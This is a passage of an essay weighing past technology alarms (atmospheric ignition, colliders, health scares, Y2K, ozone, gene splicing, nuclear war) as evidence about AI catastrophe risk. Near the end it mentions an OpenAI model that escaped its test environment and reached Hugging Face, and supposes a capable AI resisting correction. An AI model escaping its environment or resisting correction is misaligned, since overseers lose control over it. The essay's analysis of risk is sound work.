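In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the figure in 1975 as an estimate of the risk, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was "simply impossible".

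### Whether anyone can do the calculation for AI

These two physics cases should carry more weight than all the stories about trains. In both, the predicted harm was total, and specialists took it seriously enough to investigate and could then explain why it wouldn't happen. The cases also show, as sceptics say and worried people sometimes deny, that well-informed scientists have feared a new technology would end the world and been wrong. But physicists cleared the bomb and the colliders by examining the mechanism, not by observing that earlier alarms had been false.

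Even a good calculation leaves some doubt. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the argument's being sound, the probability one actually wants is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Mangano once spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ of a disaster at the LHC. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that the upper limit on the risk depends almost entirely on the chance that the safety case is wrong, though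 an error in it wouldn't itself make the collider dangerous.

The same formula applies to the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, who gave a 0.12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If that sceptic allows a 10% chance that the reasoning behind this figure is badly mistaken, and would put the risk at 5% in that case, the estimate rises to about 0.6%, five times the original. The increase comes almost entirely from the 10% and 5% figures, which nobody knows how to calculate.

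AI has no equivalent of LA-602. Teller's group could set each unknown to its most dangerous plausible value and still get the answer "safe". Doing the same with the premises of the second-species argument gives catastrophe, while setting them all to their most favourable values gives a future in which nothing much happens. Carlsmith's six-premise version lets people multiply probabilities, but those probabilities are judgements that aren't based on measured quantities.

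There is no obvious equivalent of the cosmic rays for AI either, although a reader's comment under *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay on the "doomsday prophet" objection, offers something close. It points out that the universe is about 14 billion years old, yet nobody has seen stars dimming as a runaway AI surrounds them with machinery to capture their light. This would be good evidence if many other civilisations had built advanced AI. But physicists can estimate how many cosmic rays have hit the Moon, whereas the number of alien AI projects may be zero. An AI could also ruin its makers without building anything around a star.

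Sceptics blame this on the people raising the alarm. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, complain that the case for AI doom has no standard version to answer. They say that even the closest thing to one, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers less evidence than its title would lead you to expect. Teller's fear was at least precise enough for Bethe to find the unjustified assumptions in it. The sceptics' criticism is fair, and it is a reason not to be confident in the alarm. But it doesn't provide a safety factor, and the lack of one is also a problem for confident reassurance.

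Grey goo is probably the closest of these cases to AI, because it was also an argument about machines that didn't yet exist. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology, warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves from ordinary materials might outcompete living things and consume the biosphere. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that such machines were chemically impossible, which Drexler never accepted. But in 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology didn't require free-roaming machines that copy themselves, so a runaway one was very unlikely to arise by accident and would take great effort to build deliberately. No calculation settled the question. The alarm faded largely because nobody was building the machines people feared, whereas companies are trying to build more capable AI.

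### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic can object to sorting alarms this way because every alarm looks unique to the people who raise it. Railways were faster than any earlier transport, and the atomic bomb created temperatures that nobody had produced on Earth. Kahneman's warning about treating each problem as unique applies to anyone who explains why the old cases don't count, especially someone who is worried about AI and picked the distinctions after learning how those cases turned out.

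The arithmetic also supports the sceptic. Four yes-or-no questions divide past alarms into sixteen boxes. With only five past cases, at least eleven boxes must be empty, so it's not very surprising if AI falls into one of them. A fifth question would raise the number of boxes to 32. Anyone who keeps adding questions can make any technology look unprecedented, but will then have no past cases to learn from.

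A sceptic could also ask different questions. The same commenter under *Memetic Judo #1* suggests looking at the record of ambitious machines, which tend to break when people first run them at full power, and of the promoters who promised that this time would be different. An AI takeover needs a new and complicated machine to work extremely well against determined opposition. The commenter grants that this could happen but thinks past examples make it look unlikely.

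The most serious problem for the worried side is that a physicist in 1942 could have used these same questions to show that a false alarm deserved special treatment. The alarm was that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. It predicted the end of life on Earth, came from the scientists building the bomb, and relied on a known physical process. Very few earlier alarms, if any, could have matched it on all three counts.

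I think the answer to this has to be a restriction on which distinctions count.

A distinction between past alarms should count only if someone could have drawn it before the outcome was known and there is a reason to expect it to affect the outcome.

We can sort past alarms by the size of the predicted harm and the proposed mechanism, because both can be read in the warning itself. The size of the harm matters because a society can learn from a train crash and correct its mistake, but not from its own extinction. We can also know at the time who raised the alarm, though Rössler and Calogero show how hard it can be to say who counts as a specialist, and the railway doctors show that specialists can be wrong.

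Alarms are harder to sort by what specialists concluded, because their conclusions changed over time. In the summer of 1942, physicists had raised a worry about the atomic bomb, and Bethe doubted it. In 1999, physicists were sure that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, but by 2001 some expected the LHC to make one every second. The fair comparison is with what specialists believed when someone had to decide whether to go ahead. By that standard, before anyone tested the bomb or switched on the LHC, physicists had largely agreed that neither would cause the feared disaster, while AI researchers remain divided about the risks as companies build and release more capable systems.

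A sceptic may rightly say that this division reflects ignorance about AI and isn't evidence of danger. But the ignorance was visible in advance, and it differs in kind from the ignorance of 1942. Oppenheimer and Compton left their talk in Michigan knowing that they needed further experiments, and the physicists knew which reaction to measure. The two sides of the AI debate haven't agreed on any measurement that would settle the matter.

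## Counting how often past warnings were right

The technologies on the sceptics' lists, such as writing, printing, trains and electric light, are ones that people still use and accept as safe enough. Critics say this makes the lists worthless as evidence because of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from a sample that leaves out the cases that went badly. For example, the lists leave out passenger airships, which were too dangerous for mass transport, as some people had warned, and food additives that turned out to cause cancer. If you collect only warnings about things that proved safe, every warning you collect will be wrong, however often warnings are right in general.

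That is a good objection to the lists, but the sceptics could still be right that most warnings about new technology are wrong. A biased sample can't settle the question either way. A list of cases chosen without regard to how they turned out would help. A few researchers have tried to count more carefully, mostly using warnings about health and the environment, and the share they found to be right ranges from none to more than half.

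### Thirty-one public health warnings

The nearest thing to a fair sample comes from Edward Lawless's 1977 book about public controversies over technology. In a 2004 book, the sociologist Allan Mazur re-examined 31 of these controversies, dating from 1948 to 1971, and judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. He used such old cases because scientists had learned enough since 1977 to change the verdict on many of them, according to a *Resources* review that shares the title of Mazur's book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

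About 58% of these warnings were right, so "usually wrong" does not describe them fairly. But the sample has only 31 cases, and even if they were a random draw from all such controversies, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. A sceptic could still argue that slightly more than half of health warnings are false, but not that nearly all of them are.

The cases were also not a random sample. Lawless collected controversies, so his book leaves out warnings that never caused a public dispute, including both silly ones that were forgotten and sound ones that were ignored. A reviewer who liked Mazur's book remarked in the journal *Choice* that nobody had made a comparable study of unheeded warnings that later proved true, which are the cases a worried person would most want counted.

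Mazur also looked for signs that people could have used at the time to judge which warnings to believe, and the best was the source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared alone than if the newspapers were already full of other health scares. The amount of press coverage did not predict whether a warning was true, and warnings that somebody had deliberately hyped were as likely to be valid as the rest. Talk of extinction may well be good advertising for AI companies, but these 31 cases weaken the argument that it should be disbelieved for that reason.

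The alarm about AI gets a mixed score by these signs. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the most eminent computer scientists, but their warning is largely an argument about systems that nobody has built yet, not the result of a routine experiment, such as a test that finds tumours in rats given a chemical. It has also arrived alongside many other worries about AI, such as lost jobs.

The signs may not be very reliable. Mazur found them by searching the same 31 cases, and a search through so few cases will often turn up a pattern by chance. They also fit badly with one of the most important warnings of the period, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which attacked the pesticide DDT. Resources points out that Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen. Her readers also remembered two recent scares, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and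 a true one about the drug thalidomide.

### Eighty-eight alleged cases of needless regulation

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, approached the problem from the opposite direction by studying how often governments had acted against dangers that weren't there. They searched the literature for complaints of overregulation, interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which someone had called government action needless, most of them from a few books. They then compared each case with the scientific evidence, relying where they could on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

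*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's 2013 update for the European Environment Agency, counts a case as a "regulatory false positive" if it meets two conditions. Regulators must have suspected that an activity posed a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels count as measures, but a decision to do more research does not.

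Only four of the 88 cases met the definition. The update sorts them all as follows.

| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics dismissed one harm and overlooked another | Nuclear power |
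| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk would increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Regulators acted and the risk wasn't there | Saccharin |

American regulators required warning labels on saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer, apparently through a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. They were also slow to approve irradiated food, which later reviews found safe to eat. The other two cases weren't about new technologies. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture called for extra planting because it expected a maize disease to ruin the harvest again, and in 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu pandemic that never came.

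Hansen and Tickner don't think all four decisions were foolish. A new strain of flu had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and the experts whom President Ford consulted voted unanimously to go ahead. It can be reasonable to act on a warning given what people know at the time, even if the warning turns out to be false.

### What the four cases leave out

In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) thought it an excellent idea to check how often precaution leads to mistakes, but he objected to the researchers' method. He argued that they had labelled highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values and statistical associations as proof of cause. In one type of case, he said, they had counted a risk as real because a company had contaminated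 its own product. (He may have meant benzene in Perrier water, which is among the 28.) He argued that rules like these could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might be why the researchers found so few false positives.

Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. In the 2013 update, Hansen and Tickner concede that sorting the cases is partly subjective and that other researchers might get a different number. But they say that their method is transparent enough for others to repeat, and that they reviewed enough cases to be confident that genuine false positives are rare.

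This doesn't really answer Cox. Having many cases helps if the errors are random, because some will make the risks look too large and others too small, but not if the sorting rules are biased in one direction. The rules do seem biased, because it's very hard to show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Under a similar standard, a safe product could stay in the "jury is still out" category forever.

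The share of false alarms depends heavily on how the doubtful categories are counted. Four false alarms out of 88 is about 5%. Adding the unregulated alarms brings it to 17%, and counting everything except the "real risks" as false brings it to 68%. The last figure is surely too high, since nitrites can form carcinogens in the body. But 5% is probably too low for judging alarms, because it covers only those that led to needless regulation. It leaves out the scare about coffee and pancreatic cancer because nobody regulated coffee, though that is the kind of false alarm sceptics have in mind.

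Even the 28 real risks may include some warnings that a sceptic could fairly call false, because a danger can exist and still be far smaller than people claimed. Critics of the acid rain scare had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. A US government assessment in 1996 found that most forests were not known to be suffering, but that acid rain had damaged some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east. Hansen and Tickner therefore count the risk as real, but someone who remembered predictions of forests dying everywhere might count the warning as false.

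A more basic problem is that the study began with alleged false alarms, so it can't supply an error rate for all warnings, however well the researchers sorted them. Similarly, you couldn't find out how often courts convict innocent people by re-examining only the prisoners who say they are innocent. But if most of those prisoners turned out to be guilty, you would have a reason to take such protests less seriously. The study gives a similar reason to take sceptics' lists of false alarms less seriously. The examples of needless alarm that critics of regulation chose themselves included asbestos in schools, the destruction of the ozone layer, and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer.

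Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that people ignored. Their main source for the ignored dangers is an earlier volume in the same series, which contains only ignored warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. Comparing the two collections therefore doesn't show which mistake is more common.

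### The same warnings, scored differently

Researchers with the opposite sympathies got a very different count. Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011), in *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that they had identified 26 past alarms resembling the one about global warming, and that none of the forecasts had proved correct. According to Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, they collected 71 suggestions and kept those that met three criteria: people had predicted a human catastrophe caused by human effects on the environment; experts, politicians and the media had endorsed the prediction; and there were calls for strong action. Apart from the environmental part, these criteria describe the alarm about AI quite well, and a record of 0 out of 26 would be impressive.

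The 26 alarms on Armstrong and Green's list include asbestos and lung disease, lead in petrol, second-hand smoke, and the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer. Asbestos does cause lung disease. Armstrong and Green did the scoring themselves, giving each forecast +1 if it was accurate, 0 if there was little or no effect, and −1 if things went in the opposite direction.

In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) liked the general approach but disputed the scores for the two cases he knew about. Radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, had a score of −1, which he noted would imply that breathing it saves lives. As far as he knew, it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. He thought the consensus was that electrical wiring has no effect on cancer, so the fear that it causes cancer should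 have scored 0.

Hansen and Tickner, who favour precaution, classify radon, acid rain and mercury in fish as real risks, while Armstrong and colleagues, who oppose climate regulation, count all three as failed forecasts. The disagreement extends beyond these two groups. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur as the source for the claim that the mercury alarm was false, and they consider the cranberry scare unresolved, though Resources calls it false.

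In a 2025 essay, "The Doomers Were Right", the blogger algon33 argues that many of the prophets whom sceptics mock were right, at least in part. Coffee houses did breed revolutionaries, as Scott Alexander also noted, machines did put weavers out of work, and educated people no longer recite epic poems. algon33 admits that the prophets got many details wrong, that the benefits were worth it, and that society lost less than they expected. But people who lived before these changes might think we had lost a great deal.

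Some of the essay's examples are weak. For instance, it gives no evidence that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. One reader objected that choosing cases where the doomers were right is as poor a method as choosing cases where they were wrong, and that properly rebutting the sceptics would require unbiased data. Another said that the essay is about people who predicted moral decline, whereas those who fear extinction from AI belong with the prophets of apocalypse, whose predictions have so far all been wrong.

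Both readers have a point, but the essay shows why unbiased data would be hard to get even with a complete list of alarms. Whether the coffee alarm was right depends on the question. Coffee houses did produce rebels, but they didn't destroy society, and most people would now say kings should not have closed them. Andreessen and LeCun mainly ask whether stopping the technology would have been a mistake, while algon33 asks whether the predicted change happened. To count fairly, someone would have to fix the question in advance and apply it to every case.

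### Why the share of false alarms is the wrong number

Suppose somebody did all that and found that 97% of alarms about new technology were false. That wouldn't by itself be a good reason to ignore the next one, because alarms that are mostly false can still carry information, as in the earlier example of 100 technologies.

In another invented example, danger is rarer, and 10 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous. People raise the alarm about 9 of those 10 and about 297 of the 990 harmless ones.

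| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 297 | 306 |
| No alarm | 1 | 693 | 694 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 306 alarms, 297 (97%) are false. But an alarm still raises the chance that a technology is dangerous from 1% to 9 in 306, or about 2.9%. Without an alarm, the chance falls to 1 in 694, or about 0.14%. A technology that people have warned about is therefore about twenty times as likely to be dangerous as one that nobody has warned about.

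Almost all the alarms in this example are false because danger is rare, not because people are especially bad at spotting it. They raise the alarm about 90% of dangerous technologies and 30% of harmless ones, so an alarm is three times as likely if the technology is dangerous. If those percentages stayed the same but 316 of the 1,000 technologies were dangerous, people would raise about 284 true alarms and 205 false ones. About 58% of the alarms would then be true, the same share that Mazur found. The same ability to spot danger can therefore produce mostly true alarms or almost entirely false ones, depending on how many technologies are dangerous.

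A sceptic can accept all of this and still not worry, because a 2.9% chance of danger is low. If the danger is something like a food dye that gives a few people a rash, there is no need to hurry. A 2.9% chance of human extinction would be more worrying because the stakes are higher, but higher stakes don't make the alarm any more accurate.

Such an alarm would also do little to narrow the gap between the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. It would raise the median sceptic's estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.36%, and both groups had heard the alarm about AI before they gave their estimates.

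### From health hazards to extinction

Anyone using these counts to judge AI has to decide which lessons from warnings about a sweetener or a pesticide also apply to warnings of human extinction. Some of Mazur's findings might, because they concern how scientists, campaigners and newspapers behave when they think something is dangerous, and people may behave in much the same way whether they fear cancer or extinction.

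We can't assume that warnings of extinction are right as often as health warnings, because that share depends on how common the danger is. Many chemicals harm people, so many warnings about them were right, as we'd expect. Technologies that could exterminate humanity must be much rarer. If they were one in 10,000, and people were as good at spotting them as in the invented example, an alarm would raise the chance of extinction only to about 0.03%. So the 18 valid warnings out of 31 aren't evidence that warnings of extinction are right more than half the time. But one in 10,000 is also an invented number, and counting health scares can't give us the real one.

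Gelman complained that comparing climate change with radon or power lines trivialises its risk, since those could harm only a limited number of people. But he said statisticians do estimate the chance of rare disasters from smaller, more frequent ones, and that this might work here if the extrapolation were formally part of the model. For AI, the model would need an assumption about how quickly harms become rarer as they grow from thousands of deaths to eight billion. The health cases cover only the lower end of that range, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on that assumption.

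No one can score warnings of extinction the way Mazur scored health warnings. He could call a health warning valid because some people fell ill and others were around to study them. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a Carnegie Mellon University account of research by David Rode and Paul Fischbeck, reports that they collected 79 predictions of a climate apocalypse made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 had been wrong. Rode pointed out that truly apocalyptic forecasts "can only ever be observed in their failure". Because of this observation selection effect, every forecast due by 2020 would have failed whether the danger had been negligible or humanity had been lucky.

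Those 48 failures do count against the people who made the predictions, many of whom were very confident. About 43% of the forecasts in the whole collection mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Someone who says a catastrophe is certain to happen in a particular year, and turns out to be wrong, should be less confident next time.

To work out how strongly an alarm suggests danger, the invented example used how often people raise alarms about harmless technologies and how often they raise them about dangerous ones. For extinction, someone could at least estimate the first rate by looking for cases like the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The second rate can't be estimated from past cases because no technology has wiped out humanity.

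## Telling false alarms from dangers that were averted

When Armstrong and Green scored past alarms, they gave no credit to forecasts of disasters that didn't happen. But a predicted disaster can fail to happen because the alarm was false, because people dealt with the danger, or because they were lucky. Only a false alarm is a reason to pay less attention to later alarms.

Three questions help to tell these apart:

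1. Did anyone confirm the mechanism by measurement or experiment?
2. What did people do about it, and could that have been enough?
3. What happened where people did little?

The most useful test is often to compare people who prepared with people who ignored the alarm. If the alarm was false, both groups should have done equally well. If preparation averted a real danger, those who ignored the alarm should have done worse, unless other people's work protected them too. Dangers avoided by luck are harder to identify, but they tend to involve near misses.

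Suppose you think a false alarm and an averted danger are equally likely, and then you learn that people who took no precautions came to no harm. If the alarm was false, that outcome was almost certain. If a real danger would have spared them only one time in five, the odds are now about five to one that the alarm was false. But if other people's precautions would have protected them three times in five, the odds are only about 1.7 to one. Much of the argument about Y2K is over which of these two estimates is closer to the truth.

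### Y2K

Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. The fault was real, and companies that tested for it found it. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes two of these tests. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant to the last day of 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. A Swedish utility set a nuclear reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Thomas ran Deloitte's international Y2K services, so he had a professional stake in the problem. But some systems also failed after the date changed. From January 2000 a computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

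Americans spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* puts British spending at £20 billion. Worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that little evidence supports them.

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. He points out that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year, but little went wrong there or in the many small businesses that had made no preparations. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke, keeping the expensive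 checks for a few critical systems.

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, wrote a sceptical assessment of the millennium bug that is especially valuable because he wrote it before 2000 began. He had noticed that British companies such as BT were spending over £100 million each while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic did nothing about similar equipment. In July 1998 he still put the chance of serious national disruption at 5% and the chance of no measurable economic damage at only 20%. His university then surveyed the systems in its departments and colleges. Three weeks before the new year, Anderson (1999) reported in *The Millennium Bug* that none of the faults found would have done serious harm if ignored. For example, if an electronic door lock failed, somebody could fit a metal one in half an hour.

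Italy is a weaker example than it looks, however, because it did some work, though a good deal less than the United States. Computer Weekly says that a widely quoted figure of £1.6 million for Italian spending covered only the running costs of the co-ordinating body. Thomas quotes figures that put Italy's spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion, or $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. The Americans had done most of their work before then. The firm behind those figures put their total spending at $134 billion, about four times what it gave for 1999 alone. Even if Italy had spent nothing before 1999, its total per line would be about an eighth of the American one.

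They may also have benefited from other people's work. *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, in The Conversation, notes that software companies issued patches worldwide, which protected customers who hadn't prepared. The Senate Special Committee reports that multinational companies repaired their plants abroad and that many organisations simply turned their clocks back. According to Thomas, better tools cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents, so late starters could catch up cheaply.

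Quiggin replies that if every device needed checking individually, as the experts had said, nobody could have got a free ride, and that if a free ride was possible, Australia should have taken one too. His first point is a good objection to the experts' more extreme claims. His second works for any single country but not for all of them, since somebody had to pay for the tools and press suppliers for the patches.

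The most frightening predictions concerned chips built into lifts, pipelines and power stations. Early in 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of these to fail. The Senate committee reports that by the end of the year tests pointed to 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. The sceptics were therefore right that civilisation would not collapse, and probably right that small organisations spent far too much. The warning about large financial and administrative systems was sound, and people fixed most of these systems in time. Nobody knows how much of the money was well spent because, as Quiggin complains, neither the Australian nor the American government compared the costs with the benefits afterwards. Officials had little reason to check, since they could credit the repairs for the quiet new year.

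### The ozone layer

The warning about the ozone layer began as theory. In *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, Molina and Rowland (1974) suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy the ozone that shields life from that light. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the idea, according to the website History of Information, and two years later the United States, Canada and Norway banned CFCs in aerosol sprays. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, according to the lecture notes *International Agreements on CFC Usage*.

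Measurements at Britain's Halley station in Antarctica showed that by 1984 the springtime ozone layer there was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. This was a shock because computer models had suggested that changes would stay small for at least another decade. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, blamed the habit of applying results from models of a single northern latitude to the whole world. The people who raised the alarm had been right about the chemicals but, if anything, had expected visible damage later than it came.

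Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. At first it required rich countries only to halve their CFC use, but later amendments required a phase-out.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the warning about the ozone layer had been ignored, so Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated it in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*. They assumed that ozone-depleting chemicals were never regulated and that production grew by 3% a year. In their model, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Summer levels of the radiation that burns skin more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes by 2060.

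A sceptic can fairly object that people would not have kept making more CFCs for eighty years while their sunburn got worse. The 67% figure is better read as a measure of how dangerous the chemicals were than as a forecast of what would have happened without the treaty. But a sceptic who makes this objection accepts that the danger was real and assumes that people would eventually have responded to it.

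The ozone layer is recovering slowly and unevenly. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reports that the 2025 ozone hole was one of the smallest in recent decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the hole with NASA, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole averaged 9.6 million square miles, and could have been one to two million larger if the atmosphere still held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as in 2000. Anyone judging the treaty by a single year's hole could have reached opposite conclusions in 2025 and 2026.

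This is a very clear case of an averted danger, though Armstrong and Green scored it as a failed forecast.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that might spread antibiotic resistance or toxin production among bacteria, and on experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

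Researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards matched to the estimated risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976.

Then the evidence began to favour the sceptics. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* colonised people's intestines poorly. When government scientists spliced a mouse virus into bacteria and gave them to mice, the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The institutes began relaxing the rules at the end of the 1970s and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Biologists have since done vast numbers of these experiments, and the feared epidemic has not occurred.

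The relaxation provides unusually good evidence on the third question. People removed most of the precautions and nothing terrible happened, so the precautions probably hadn't been preventing a disaster. The alarm about ordinary gene splicing was mostly false, though this doesn't show that experiments that deliberately make a dangerous virus worse are safe. The alarm also hindered research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a British biological defence establishment to find a secure enough laboratory. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

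Those burdens were modest compared with the harm that too little caution could have done if the danger had been real, and scientists could lift the rules once they knew more. Sceptics may count this case as a false alarm, but it's harder for them to use it as an argument against taking alarms seriously, because scientists learned that this one was false by taking it seriously enough to run experiments under containment.

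### Nuclear war

In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years if the arms race continued. The arms race continued, but no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Mueller is right to count predictions like Snow's as failures, and they should embarrass anyone who expresses similar certainty about AI.

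The predicted nuclear war never happened, but that doesn't mean the danger was imaginary. Hiroshima had shown what the weapons could do, and governments worked hard to avoid a war. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line, and the United States put electronic locks on many of its warheads. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. We have no case that shows what would have happened if governments had done nothing, because every nuclear power had strong reasons not to start such a war.

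There were near misses, however. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though accounts differ. In November 1979 American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. A faulty chip caused a similar scare the following June. In September 1983 sunlight on clouds triggered a false warning of five American missiles in a Soviet satellite system. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a malfunction and told his superiors so.

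A sceptic can argue that these incidents show the safeguards working. That is fairly convincing for 1979 and 1980, when American officers checked the warnings against other sensors and found no sign of an attack. It is less convincing for 1962 and 1983, when the outcome seems to have depended more on who happened to be on duty. The failed predictions are good evidence that nuclear war was not nearly certain, but the near misses show that careful management can't be the only reason it was avoided.

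### What sceptics lose and gain

Claim (a), that alarms are poor evidence of danger, looks weaker once we remove ozone and part of Y2K from the list of false alarms. Worried people usually make only this point, but the same cases also support claim (b), that dangerous technologies get managed. The ozone case shows that scientists' warnings can be right, and it is also one of the best examples of people solving a global problem.

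Sceptics tend to miss how much claim (b) depends on people continuing to heed warnings. Suppose people manage 90% of the dangers they heed and 30% of those they ignore. If they heed 80% of real dangers, they manage 78% of them. If a sceptic notices this figure and persuades everyone to relax, so that they heed only 20%, the success rate falls to 42%. The numbers are invented, but the rate would fall with any numbers for which heeding a danger makes people more likely to manage it.

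A sceptic can answer that presuming AI is manageable already assumes that people will do the work of making it safe, as LeCun's comparison with turbojets does. That position is reasonable, but it's closer to the worried side's than it sounds, since Ngo also allows that a concerted effort could succeed. The two sides still disagree about how hard that effort would be with AI.

### What made management possible

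In the cases that went well, people knew of a fix, could see early harm, had time to act, and could undo their mistakes.

Y2K had all four of these features, at least for ordinary business systems. Programmers could store the year as four digits, or tell a program to read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. Small failures gave early warning. Thomas recounts that in 1992 a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88". Everyone knew the deadline, and a company could usually correct a wrong bill.

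Industry could develop substitutes for CFCs, and the Antarctic ozone hole made the harm visible. The treaty came thirteen years after the hypothesis, which turned out to be soon enough. The damage is reversible, but recovery takes about a human lifetime. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives about 2066 as the expected date for Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level, nearly eighty years after the treaty. The biologists could reverse a mistake more easily, since they could stop an experiment, destroy the bacteria and start again.

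Nuclear weapons met these conditions poorly. Leaders would have had minutes to respond to a warning, nobody could undo a nuclear exchange, and the public didn't hear of some near misses until years later. The world has still avoided nuclear war. Perhaps the conditions aren't strictly necessary, or perhaps the world was lucky.

AI does produce visible early problems, such as the OpenAI model that got out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, people will have decades to respond. But researchers have no agreed way to fix a highly capable system with the wrong goals, and their ability to undo a mistake would depend partly on whether the system resisted correction.

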